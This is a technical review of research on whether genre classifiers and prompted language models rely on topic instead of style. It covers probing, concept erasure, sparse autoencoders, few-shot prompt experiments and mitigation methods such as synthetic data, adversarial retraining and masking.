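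In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple classifiers could identify a text's genre from the internal vectors of Mistral-7B, a general language model. They averaged the vectors over each text and trained the classifiers on the averages. The best macro-F1 was 0.71 on CORE texts, with genres merged into eight categories, and 0.98 on machine-written passages in five categories, such as narrative and code. Deeper layers gave better results.

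A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. Researchers check for this with a control task, training the same kind of probe on labels with no linguistic meaning, such as a random label for each word. A probe that also does well on these can memorise arbitrary labels. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used a related check, training probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights. These probes did worse than those trained on the pretrained model, so pretraining had made genre easier for a probe to detect.

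The researchers say this means that their probes do not rely on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because the random copy only controls for what an untrained network would provide. Pretraining also makes topics easier to detect, so a probe could recognise sports reports, one of the CORE categories, by their subject. Testing the probe on reversed pairings of genre and topic would be more informative.

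### Is a readable property a used one?

Suppose a classifier stores two numbers for each text, *s* for the past tense and *t* for politics, and calculates its score for News as 2*t* + 0*s*. A probe can read the tense perfectly from *s*, but changing the tense will never change the label.

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. They studied systems that match academic passages by author. The systems had the same pretrained model, training data and loss, and differed only in how they compared two passages. One averaged all the token vectors in each passage, while another compared the tokens directly. The system that compared tokens found 48.5% of the right passages among its top 20 results, while the one that averaged them found only 12.1%. Probes did not reveal this difference,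 because they could read style features equally well from both systems. For average word length, they explained about 58% of the variation in each system, and also in an unrelated model trained to match texts by meaning.

Kulumba and colleagues tested where the systems used information about authors. They ran a passage by the wrong author through a system, replaced its vectors at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and checked whether the ranking recovered. The ranking recovered from about layer 10 in the averaging system and layers 15 to 16 in the others. These locations are hard to interpret because, if the patch replaced every vector at a layer, all later layers would receive exactly what they receive for the right author, and the ranking should recover at any depth. The patches also swapped whole vectors, so they do not show which style features mattered.

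Erasure is a more specific test. A researcher removes one property from the vectors and sees whether the classifier's output changes. If a single direction *u* of length one represents the property, the simplest way is to subtract that component:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

LEACE, a more refined method, prevents any linear probe from detecting a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about documents' source or language from their embeddings, after which texts from different sources no longer formed separate clusters. The removal worked best when the property lay along the directions in which the embeddings varied most.

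Linear erasure can leave traces of a property that a more flexible classifier can detect. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), accuracy at predicting a property apparently fell only from 88.0% to 84.5% after linear erasure with LEACE, where guessing would score 50%. A neural classifier with several layers above the erased one might recover the property in the same way. An unchanged label after erasure therefore does not prove that the classifier ignored the property.

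When genre and topic are correlated, erasing topic completely also means erasing genre, even from a classifier that used only style. In the invented collection where 90% of news texts and 10% of reviews are about politics, any vector that identifies the genre also predicts the topic with 90% accuracy. Researchers would need to fit the erasure on texts in which each topic is equally common in every genre.

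### Directions for style and topic

Erasure assumes that a direction in the model's vector space can represent a property. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) sets out the broader hypothesis that a model's internal vector is approximately a weighted sum of many directions, each representing one feature of content, syntax or style, with only a few active at a time. Researchers can look for these directions without labels by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a small number of active features.

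Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features linked to informal language in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". Because the same word appears in both uses, detecting the word alone can't distinguish them. For each language, they listed the 100 features, out of 131,072, that were most often active for slang compared with literal uses. At one of the two layers they studied, ten features were on all three lists. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and at most 7.

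They then added the average direction of those ten features to the model's vectors while it generated text. In six languages not used to find the features, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, which correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ratings in the four languages that people checked. Still, a random set of features did not have the same effect, so the direction does influence how formal the output is.

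It may not represent style alone. When "fire" is used informally, it means a compliment rather than a blaze, so some of the features could be responding to praise. Kialy and colleagues accept this and call the features strongly associated with informality, without claiming that they are free of content. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, go further and argue that such features are best understood as themes rather than as directions for steering a model. The results on formality suggest that at least some features can both represent themes and steer a model.

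A direction that is good for detecting a property may be poor for changing it. Suppose formal and informal texts differ by 1 on average along each of two independent axes, but texts within each group vary widely on the first axis (a standard deviation of 3) and little on the second (0.5). The best linear probe weights each axis by the difference divided by the variance, which gives 0.11 and 4, so it almost ignores the first axis. The line between the two group averages gives both axes equal weight. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the line between the averages than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. If the same holds for genre, pushing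 a classifier's vectors along a probe's direction could have little effect even when the classifier uses the property.

Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to classifiers. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool that shows which passages activate a feature and how the feature's strength relates to the probability of each label. They found a feature for sports statistics in a classifier of news topics. In a genre classifier, the same feature could be a topic shortcut. To test this, researchers could switch it off and see whether sports reports lost the label News while reviews of sports equipment kept their own label.

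## Do large language models rely on topic when they classify from a prompt?

Large language models can classify texts without fine-tuning, so they don't need a genre training set that could teach them to rely on topic. However, they can still learn to do so from the examples in a prompt. In a 2024 study, all six models tested classified genre less accurately when those examples were about different topics from the test texts. Newer models have since replaced all six, and nobody appears to have published a similar test on models released in 2026.

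### How a prompt can carry a confound

A zero-shot prompt contains the text to classify and a list of labels, usually with a short definition of each. A few-shot prompt also contains some labelled examples. The model answers by predicting the next words. The examples don't change its weights, but self-attention mixes information from them into the vectors for the new text, so different examples can lead to a different label.

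The 2024 study *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* includes a prompt with five product reviews labelled "Class 1" and five personal blog posts labelled "Class 2", but the prompt does not name the genres. One of the reviews praises a book about a long hike, and one of the blog posts describes a small child with an injured arm. If the other examples are similar, Class 1 could equally well be reviews or texts about books.

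The test texts are all about entertainment. A model that classifies by genre will put an album review in Class 1 and a blog post about a concert in Class 2. A model that classifies by topic will probably put both in Class 1, because music is closer to books than to childcare. A model that relies on topic alone should therefore score about 50%, the same as guessing.

The mix of topics in a prompt matters because examples that fit both a genre rule and a topic rule don't show which rule is correct. Suppose a model gives each example a 90% chance of fitting the correct rule. Ten examples that fit both rules leave the odds between them unchanged. A review about childcare fits the genre rule but not the topic rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of genre by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A second such review raises the factor to 81. Real models may not weigh rules this way, but the ambiguity is the same.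 On-topic examples reduce it, just as on-topic training sets do for fine-tuned classifiers.

### The 2023 ChatGPT trial

Roussinov and Sharoff tested this in March and April 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They drew 72 random combinations of two genres and a topic. For each genre, they gave ChatGPT five examples, chosen with the topic model from their work on fine-tuned classifiers. People scored 88%, while ChatGPT scored 83% with on-topic examples but only 42% with off-topic ones.

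Reliance on topic should lead to a score of about 50% on a two-way choice, the same as chance, so it does not explain a score of 42%. Part of the cause may be an error that Roussinov and Sharoff noticed in ChatGPT's answers. They had asked it to list three criteria, apply each one to the test text, and combine the results. When combining them, it sometimes swapped the two classes, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. This and other errors were more common with off-topic examples.

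Chance could also explain the 42% accuracy. The paper doesn't state how many texts ChatGPT classified for each combination, but the sample prompt contains one. If every prompt did, 42% means 30 right answers out of 72, and coin flips would score that low or lower about one time in ten. The 41-point gap between on-topic and off-topic examples is much harder to explain by chance, because its margin of error would be only about 14 points.

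### Six models in 2024

In December 2024, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina followed up the trial by testing six models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude series. For each of the 25 topics, they picked a random pair of genres and gave the models five examples per genre and ten test texts, so each accuracy figure covers 250 texts. As before, the prompt called the genres "Class 1" and "Class 2".

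The basic prompt asked for at least three differences between the classes and then for the labels. The researchers also tried two sets of extra instructions with the off-topic examples. The short version asked for differences in genre or writing style, "but not in topics or length". The detailed version listed features to consider, including formality, sentence structure, grammatical person, step-by-step advice and questions to the reader. It also told the model not to use topic or mention subjects such as business, travel and health.

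| Model | On-topic, basic prompt | Off-topic, basic prompt | Off-topic, short instructions | Off-topic, detailed instructions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6% | 70.8% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 14% |
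| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 66.0% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 60.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% | 23% |

The last column is the gain from the detailed instructions divided by the gap between on-topic and off-topic examples. For GPT-4o, this is (76.0 − 68.8) / (90.4 − 68.8), or 7.2 / 21.6.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model with on-topic examples but only the fourth most accurate with off-topic ones. Guessing scores 50%, so GPT-4o lost more than half of its advantage over chance. GPT-3.5 lost 10.4 points, whereas ChatGPT, which also ran on a version of GPT-3.5, lost 41 points in a 2023 trial. That trial asked for the answer in separate steps, which gave ChatGPT more chances to go wrong, so the 41-point drop is a poor estimate of how much topic matters.

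BERT fine-tuned on the same small number of off-topic examples scored 64.4%, level with Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly above GPT-3.5. Only the better of the larger models clearly outperformed it.

The 33% reduction in the gap may exaggerate how far the detailed instructions reduced reliance on topic, because the researchers did not test them with on-topic examples. If the instructions had also raised GPT-4o's on-topic score to 94%, the gap would have shrunk only from 21.6 to 18 points, or by 17%. The instructions also told the model what kind of classes to look for. The basic prompt left the two classes unnamed, so sorting the texts by topic was a valid reading of the request.

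### Which differences are larger than the margin of error?

All six gaps are larger than their 95% margins of error. With 250 texts, the margin for a single score is 5.7 points at an accuracy of 70% and 3.7 points at 90%. The margin for a difference between two scores is larger because both scores are uncertain. GPT-4o's gap of 21.6 points has a margin of 6.8 points, by the same formula as for the four kinds of edit. The smallest gaps, 8.8 points for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, have margins of 7.0 and 7.5 points.

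None of the gains from the detailed instructions exceeds its margin of error. GPT-4o gained 7.2 points, with a margin of 7.8, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 6.4 points, with margins of 7.6 and 7.1. If both prompts covered the same texts, McNemar's test would be more sensitive, because it counts only the texts that a model classified correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. GPT-4o's gain of 18 texts would be significant if its results differed between the prompts on no more than 84 texts. That is plausible, but the researchers report this test only for the gaps between on-topic and off-topic examples. All six models improved, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance.

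On the other hand, the 250 texts are not fully independent, because they come in groups of ten and a bad set of examples can cause errors throughout a group. If errors within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the margins would be √(1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.38 times as wide. GPT-4o's gap would still be well outside its margin, but the two gaps of 8.8 points would not.

### Which instructions helped?

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina also removed parts of the detailed instructions and tested GPT-4o again.

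| Instructions, with off-topic examples | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed, complete | 76.0% |
| With half of the style features | 75.2% |
| Without the explanation of topical features | 74.4% |
| Without the list of style features | 72.8% |
| Basic prompt | 68.8% |

Leaving out the list of style features lowered performance twice as much as leaving out the explanation of what counts as topical. This suggests that telling the model what to look for helped more than telling it what to ignore, but the two results differ by only four texts out of 250, so this ranking could easily be wrong.

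The exact wording of the prompts made little difference. When GPT-4o paraphrased them, three versions of the detailed prompt scored between 75.6% and 76.4%, and three versions of the basic prompt scored between 67.6% and 68.4%. The gain from the detailed prompt is therefore not explained by how it happened to be worded, though it could still be due to which texts were chosen for the test.

### Detecting machine-written text

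The same study tested whether models could distinguish human-written texts from machine-written ones. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the machine texts, each matching the topic and style of an argument, a news report or a review from the corpus. This time the prompts asked only for labels and gave no criteria.

| Model | On-topic, basic prompt | Off-topic, basic prompt | Off-topic, detailed instructions | Share of gap recovered |
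|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 65.2% | 85.2% | 114% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2% | 68.4% | 76.4% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 66.0% | No gap |

The gains here are larger than for genre, and the first three models' gains exceed their margins of error. GPT-4o shows the clearest gain, at 20.0 points with a margin of error of 7.4.

The machine texts copied the topics of the human ones, so topic should have had little systematic link with the classes. Three of the four models still did worse with off-topic examples. With only five examples per class, the topics could have differed between classes by chance, and the models may have relied on that difference. Unfamiliar wording may also have hurt performance, as it may with fine-tuned genre classifiers, so a topic shortcut may not explain all of GPT-4o's 21.6-point gap for genre.

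### Classifying from definitions

People who use a language model to label genres would normally name and define the genres in the prompt. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested this zero-shot approach with nine models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with X-GENRE, a base-sized XLM-RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on only 1,772 texts. X-GENRE beat most of the prompted models at genre classification, and its advantage was clearest on the curated tests in Slovenian, Croatian and Macedonian, which have 80 texts each.

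CLASSLA, a centre for research on South Slavic languages, publishes the classifier. The classifier's documentation page, *X-GENRE classifier*, gives scores for several of the same models on an English test, EN-GINCO, and a multilingual test that covers ten languages, including those three.

| Model | English, macro-F1 | English, micro-F1 | Multilingual, macro-F1 | Multilingual, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
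| X-GENRE classifier | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.620 | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.586 | 0.684 | 0.741 | 0.738 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.541 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.733 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.494 | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.622 |

In English, CLASSLA's classifier outperforms all the others only on macro-F1, which depends heavily on the single legal text in EN-GINCO, although CLASSLA concludes that it outperforms them overall. GPT-4o labelled about 200 of the 272 English texts correctly, compared with 186 for the classifier, but the difference could be due to chance. Prompted models have also improved. An earlier version of CLASSLA's page lists GPT-4 with a micro-F1 of 0.65 in July 2023.

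The classifier's multilingual lead is larger, but the choice of texts may have favoured it. The test leaves out texts "predicted with a confidence score below 0.80". If those predictions came from the X-GENRE classifier, which seems likely, its makers removed the texts it classified with low confidence. That would give it an advantage over the other models, unless the removed texts were just as hard for them.

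None of these scores measures reliance on topic. A zero-shot prompt has no examples that could link genre to topic, but a model may have learned during pretraining that news is often about politics. The X-GENRE definitions mostly describe purpose and style, such as reported speech in news and words like "must" in instructions. However, the definition of legal texts includes legal terms, which also indicate a topic. Researchers could test whether zero-shot models rely on topic by comparing their accuracy on common pairings of genre and topic with their accuracy on rare ones, such as news reports about knitting.

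### Unseen genres in AraGenre 2026

The 2026 Arabic competition tested prompted models on genres for which they had definitions but no labelled examples. The three best teams all used such models, according to El-Haj and colleagues:

- **Thaka** had a language model choose among the definitions, and then had two more models check the labels against the full list of 74 genres.
- **HP** had Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite label the test texts, and fine-tuned two Arabic BERT models on about 28,000 of these labels.
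- **NAMAA** replaced its fine-tuned classifiers, which had generalised poorly, with zero-shot DeepSeek. It took a vote over three answers and used Claude to help settle disagreements.

Their macro-F1 on the specific genres was 0.51 to 0.57, well above the average of 0.32 for all 17 teams. A system that matched each text to the definition with the nearest embedding scored 0.20. Prompted models therefore seem to use definitions better, although the systems differed in many other ways.

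The competition cannot show whether this success came from style, because content partly defines some of the genres and the organisers did not vary topic separately from genre.

### How large is the gap in current models?

No one has measured the size of the topic gap in current models. Higher accuracy does not guarantee a smaller gap, since GPT-4o had both the highest on-topic score in 2024 and the largest gap. Better models could still have a smaller gap because they recognise from the examples that the classes are genres.

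The closest work on newer models deals with tasks other than classification. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and four other models some reviews by one author, and asked them for a new review in the same style on a different topic. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to imitate authors best, but largely because it reused text from the examples. It was also the only model for which the similarity between the old and new topics reliably predicted the result. This suggests that some recent models still have difficulty separating an author's style from the content of the examples, though the same may not be true when they classify text.

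*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Using examples from a different genre made no substantial difference, whether the models were prompted or fine-tuned. This result is reassuring about unfamiliar texts, but the examples probably carried no comparable confound, because logical relations between sentences have no obvious link with genre.

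A new test would be cheap, since the 2024 study cost about $200 in fees. Researchers should use named genres as well as unnamed classes, and try every set of instructions with both on-topic and off-topic examples. They would also need more texts, about 900 independent ones for each condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%.

### Do a model's stated criteria show what it used?

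Both genre studies asked the models to write down criteria before classifying. If these criteria were accurate, researchers could read them to find out whether a model had relied on topic.

Some of ChatGPT's criteria in 2023 were explicitly about topic, such as that the Class 1 texts were about musicians and their careers. Roussinov and Sharoff found such criteria more often with off-topic examples, which is some evidence that the examples had steered ChatGPT toward topic. However, they observed this informally and did not count the cases.

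Other criteria mixed style with topic. One contrasted formal and informal language, but its examples of formal wording included "certified gold", a term from the record industry. ChatGPT applied this criterion to an encyclopaedia article about a French bandleader and classified it correctly, explaining that the article was formal and contained terms and names related to music and history. We can't tell from this explanation whether ChatGPT chose the label because of the formality or the music. In other cases, ChatGPT applied a different criterion from the one it had stated.

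A list of criteria that never mentions topic is not good evidence that the model ignored topic. The detailed instructions in the 2024 study prohibited the models from mentioning topics, so a model could have left topic out of its list but still used it to choose labels. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina report that accuracy tended to be higher when fewer criteria were about topic, but the instructions could have separately raised accuracy and reduced the number of topic criteria. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine the mechanism.

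A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model chose a label. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) presents evidence from classroom discussions that a model's reasoning predicts whether its label is correct, which could help people decide which labels to check. But a model may write differently about a text just because the text is difficult, so the result does not show which words determined the label.

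Researchers can test a model's explanation for a label by editing style and topic separately. Suppose the explanation for labelling a text as instructions is that it contains commands. If editing the topic changes the label but removing the commands does not, the explanation is a poor one.

They could also have the model label the same texts again using its own criteria without the examples. If the labels changed much more than they do when the original prompt is repeated, the examples must have supplied something the criteria left out. Matching labels would be weaker evidence, because a model can apply a criterion about formality by looking for words like "certified gold".

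## What makes a classifier rely less on topic?

Reducing a classifier's reliance on topic can help show what caused it. If a classifier does better on new topics after researchers break the link between topic and genre in its training data, that link was probably part of the cause. However, most remedies also change something else, such as the amount of training data or the words the classifier has seen. Some researchers have tested these remedies on genre, but much of the evidence comes from authorship research, where topic causes a similar problem.

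### Writing texts about the missing topic

A training set may contain reviews of albums and hotels but none of medicines. Roussinov and Sharoff filled such gaps with synthetic texts from T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They trained a separate generator for each genre:

1. Pick the ten words in each off-topic training text that best represent its topics, and keep them in their original order.
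2. Train each generator to rebuild the texts of its genre from those keywords.
3. Take keywords from unlabelled texts about the missing topic, and have each generator write a text from them.
4. Train the classifier on the original texts plus an equal number of synthetic ones.

If the word *w* occurs *n* times in the text *D*, its score as a keyword is

score(*w*, *D*) = *n* × Σ<sub>t</sub> *L*(*D*, *t*) × *L*(*w*, *t*)

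where *L*(*D*, *t*) and *L*(*w*, *t*) measure how strongly the text and the word belong to topic *t*. Suppose a text scores 0.8 for entertainment and 0.2 for travel. If "album" occurs three times and scores 0.5 for entertainment alone, its total is 3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.2. A single "hotel" that scores 0.5 for travel alone gets only 0.1.

The generated texts were crude. Given keywords from a reggae review, including "music", "fire" and "album", the generator for encyclopaedia articles produced a muddled biography of a performer, and the generator for instructions produced a question about a release date. But the same keywords now appeared in several genres, so a classifier could no longer use them to identify the genre.

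The table shows RoBERTa-large's average F1 on the missing topics, multiplied by 100, with 1,000 texts of each kind per genre.

| Training texts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Real off-topic texts | 78.8 |
| The same plus synthetic texts without topic control | 79.0 |
| The same plus synthetic texts from random off-topic keywords | 78.6 |
| The same plus synthetic texts from on-topic keywords | 81.7 |
| Synthetic on-topic texts alone | 78.6 |
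| Real on-topic texts | 94.9 |

The on-topic keywords closed 18% of the gap between off-topic and on-topic training. With only 30 real texts per genre, they raised F1 from 52.1 to 58.1, closing 24% of the gap. Generating more texts did not help much, and 5,000 synthetic texts per genre gave an F1 of 81.5.

When Roussinov and Sharoff shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, the gain disappeared, so it did not come from extra text alone. However, shuffling also teaches the classifier to associate styles with the wrong genres, which could cancel any benefit from breaking the link between topic and genre.

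The result for random keywords is more informative. If those keywords were spread evenly over the genres, the synthetic texts weakened the usual links between topic and genre without making the missing topic familiar. Because these texts didn't help, the result would then suggest that much of the benefit of on-topic keywords came from familiar vocabulary. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such crude texts may have weakened the links only slightly.

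The effect also varied widely between topics. With 1,000 texts per genre, F1 rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software but fell from 93.8 to 88.5 on business. It rose on 17 topics and fell on eight, including six of the eight on which the classifier had already scored above 84. Synthetic texts seem to help mainly on topics where the classifier did poorly without them, although chance differences between training runs would produce some of the same pattern.

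Roussinov and Sharoff suggest that recovery is difficult when a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre, as law does in news reports. Results from the smallest training sets fit this explanation, with F1 on law falling from 51.3 to 47.0. But with 1,000 texts per genre, F1 on law rose from 75.2 to 83.2, so the generators may only have needed more examples.

### Rewriting texts with newer language models

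Newer models can rewrite a real text, which should give more natural results than building one from ten keywords. *CoBA* (2025) describes a method that breaks a text into short statements of who did what, changes some so that the text needs a different label, and has a language model write a new text from the edited statements. The new text keeps the words suspected of being shortcuts. *SALAD* (2025) combines machine-written counterfactuals with contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing similar and dissimilar texts.

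*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies the idea to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A language model makes small edits that change the correct answer but keep a phrase that usually goes with one particular answer. Several language models check the edits, and people check the validation set.

None of these methods was designed for genre, but the same arithmetic applies. In the invented collection, 90 of 100 news texts and 10 of 100 reviews are about politics. If a model rewrites every text in the other genre, keeping its topic, and the rewrites are added to the originals, each genre has 100 texts about politics and 100 on other topics, so topic no longer predicts genre.

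The rewriting can create a new shortcut, though. Of the 100 political reviews, 90 are now machine-written, compared with 10 of the 100 political news texts. A classifier that recognises machine writing could learn that machine-written texts about politics are usually reviews. Researchers could prevent this by having the model rewrite every text in both genres and training only on the rewritten versions.

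*StyleDistance* (2024) describes paraphrases that change only style. Rewriting a text in another genre would also have to change its purpose, for example by adding a judgement when a report becomes a review.

### Retraining on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds successfully attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels. Lepekhin and Sharoff did this with the texts for which TextFooler had changed the classifier's prediction, then tested the new classifiers on texts from other sources. The English test set had 400 texts for each of ten genres, including Amazon reviews and legal codes, and the Russian one had 3,553 LiveJournal posts.

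| Added texts | English accuracy | Russian accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% ± 2.6 | 76.0% ± 0.3 |
| From attacks with 15 candidates per word | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 75.6% ± 0.8 |
| With 30 candidates | 77.1% ± 1.0 | 75.5% ± 0.9 |
| With 50 candidates | 77.6% ± 2.9 | 75.6% ± 0.5 |

Accuracy rose by up to 4.9 points in English but did not improve in Russian. Because 15 candidates per word worked best in English, Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude that the quality of the attacks matters more than their number. The overlapping ranges and the Russian results make that conclusion doubtful.

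Even the English gain is somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of results by genre for the English test, apparently from different training runs. The captions of one English table and the Russian table also seem to be swapped. The table labelled English gives a recall of 0.561 for Information, which is impossible with 400 texts but matches 96 of the 171 Russian ones. Each English genre has 400 texts, so averaging the recalls gives the accuracy.

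| English results | Run A, before | Run A, after | Run B, before | Run B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Argument | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| F1, Promotion | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| F1, Information | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| F1, Legal | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, all genres | 78% | 79% | 72% | 79% |

The gain from retraining is about 1 point in one comparison and 8 in the other, mostly because the original classifiers differ so much. Retraining may therefore have made results more consistent without improving much on a good original classifier.

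The classifier did worse on legal texts in both runs. TextFooler had often replaced "shall", a typical word in legal texts, with words such as "hereof". Adding these altered texts to the training data could have led the classifier to give "shall" less weight, although the paper does not test this.

These results provide little evidence about reliance on topic. Many of TextFooler's edits replaced common verbs, which left the link between topic and genre largely intact. Adding the attacked texts also enlarged the English training set by about a third. A comparison with randomly edited copies would show whether the attacks themselves mattered.

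### Does resistance to one attack carry over?

Lepekhin and Sharoff report that the same attacks no longer work on the new collection. If they mean only that the old edits fail, this is weak evidence of resistance, because the classifier was trained on those edits. Searching for new edits that fool the retrained classifier would be a stricter test, and trying a different kind of attack would be stricter still.

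The evidence is clearer for spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a BERT classifier trained on a few kinds of attack, including one that inserts characters, with one trained on the full range. The classifier with limited training was at most 2.3 points worse on five unfamiliar attacks of the same general kind as inserting characters, but it was 4.0 points worse on reordered text and 19.8 points worse on homoglyphs, which replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

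*destroR* (2025) reports that training Bangla classifiers on one attack also made other attacks less successful. But all the classifiers in that comparison had already received some adversarial training, so the comparison does not show how much protection the training added.

Changing a text's topic alters far more of it than TextFooler does by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. There is little reason to expect a genre classifier that resists TextFooler to also cope with a new topic, so researchers need to test the two separately.

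### Merging collections

Merging collections can weaken a topic shortcut if topic and genre are linked differently in each. If a second collection reverses the invented collection's 90/10 pairing, topic doesn't predict genre in the combined data. The shortcut remains if both collections have the same pairing.

Lepekhin and Sharoff merged the Russian FTD texts with a much larger collection from LiveJournal. The table gives the accuracy of XLM-RoBERTa combined with RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT.

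| Training data | Tested on FTD | Tested on LiveJournal |
|---|---|---|
| FTD | 84.0% | 67.1% |
| LiveJournal | 70.1% | 77.5% |
| Both | 82.6% | 77.0% |

Training on both sources together was 10 to 12 points better than training on only the other source, but slightly worse than training on the test source alone. The classifier may have learned the habits of both sources without learning a more general idea of genre. One would have to test it on a third source to find out.

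LiveJournal's promotional texts remained difficult even with merged training data. Merging raised XLM-RoBERTa's F1 on these texts from 0.26 to 0.47, about the same as the 0.48 from training on LiveJournal alone. Adding advertisements for internet services, which FTD lacked, probably helped.

Merging datasets can also make the source a confound. Legal texts make up 4.8% of the FTD training texts but only 0.16% of the LiveJournal ones, so anything that identifies a text as coming from FTD, such as leftover formatting, becomes evidence that its genre is Legal. If each source had the same mix of genres, knowing the source would no longer help predict the genre.

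*Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* presents X-GENRE as further evidence for merging datasets, because the classifier trained on it scored higher than those trained on the separate datasets. But the paper tested each classifier on its own dataset with its own labels, and X-GENRE leaves out labels that did not match across datasets, so the higher score could reflect an easier task.

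### Masking content words

Masking hides topic words before the text reaches the classifier. *POSNoise* (2020) describes a method that keeps function words, contractions and a list of general-purpose adverbs and verbs, and replaces topic-related words with their parts of speech. "Scan the code on the handlebar" might become "VERB the NOUN on the NOUN". The sentence still begins with a verb, so some evidence that it is a command remains.

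Wang compares several tests of masking in authorship identification. Stamatatos replaced the less frequent words with a placeholder, and Sundararajan and Woodard masked nouns. Both studies used fairly simple models.

| Words masked | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent words | New topics | 66.2% | 75.1% |
| Less frequent words | Same topic | 80.6% | 78.2% |
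| Proper nouns | New topics | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Common nouns | New topics | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| Common nouns | Single collection of film reviews | 64.8% | 50.5% |

The gains on new topics suggest that some of the hidden words had been misleading. But masking all common nouns did not help on new topics, and it hurt performance on the film reviews. Nouns reflect an author's word choice as well as the topic, so hiding them also removes useful evidence.

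Neural models have often done worse with fixed masks. In one comparison that Wang reports, masking by part of speech lowered the share of correct matches among the top eight results from 22.6% to 19.1%, while random masking raised it to 24.7%. The random method, as *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) explains, uses word frequency to identify likely content words and hides a random selection of them during training. The model is shown enough of these words to learn an author's habits, but can't depend on any one of them.

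These results may not hold for genre classification, so a mask meant for that task has to be tested on it. Wang considers proper nouns the safest words to remove when identifying authors, but Petrenz and Webber found that keeping them did no harm to genre classification on new topics.

### Separate encoders for style and content

A further approach leaves the text intact and tries to separate style from content inside the model. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, present EAVAE, which has one encoder for style and another for content. They first trained the style encoder to match texts by author, using 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. They then trained the complete system to minimise

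loss = −log *P*(*d* | *z<sub>s</sub>*, *z<sub>c</sub>*) + *β<sub>s</sub>K<sub>s</sub>* + *β<sub>c</sub>K<sub>c</sub>* + *λL*<sub>dis</sub>

The vectors *z<sub>s</sub>* and *z<sub>c</sub>* represent the style and content of the document *d*. The first term is low when a generator can rebuild the document from both vectors. *K<sub>s</sub>* and *K<sub>c</sub>* penalise vectors that carry a lot of information, which discourages storing the same fact twice. *L*<sub>dis</sub> is low when the system correctly predicts whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors have similar topics. The system must also generate a written explanation for each prediction.

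Man and colleagues used pairs of texts by the same author on different topics and pairs by different authors on similar topics. As with the Reddit triplets, matching by topic would give the wrong answer.

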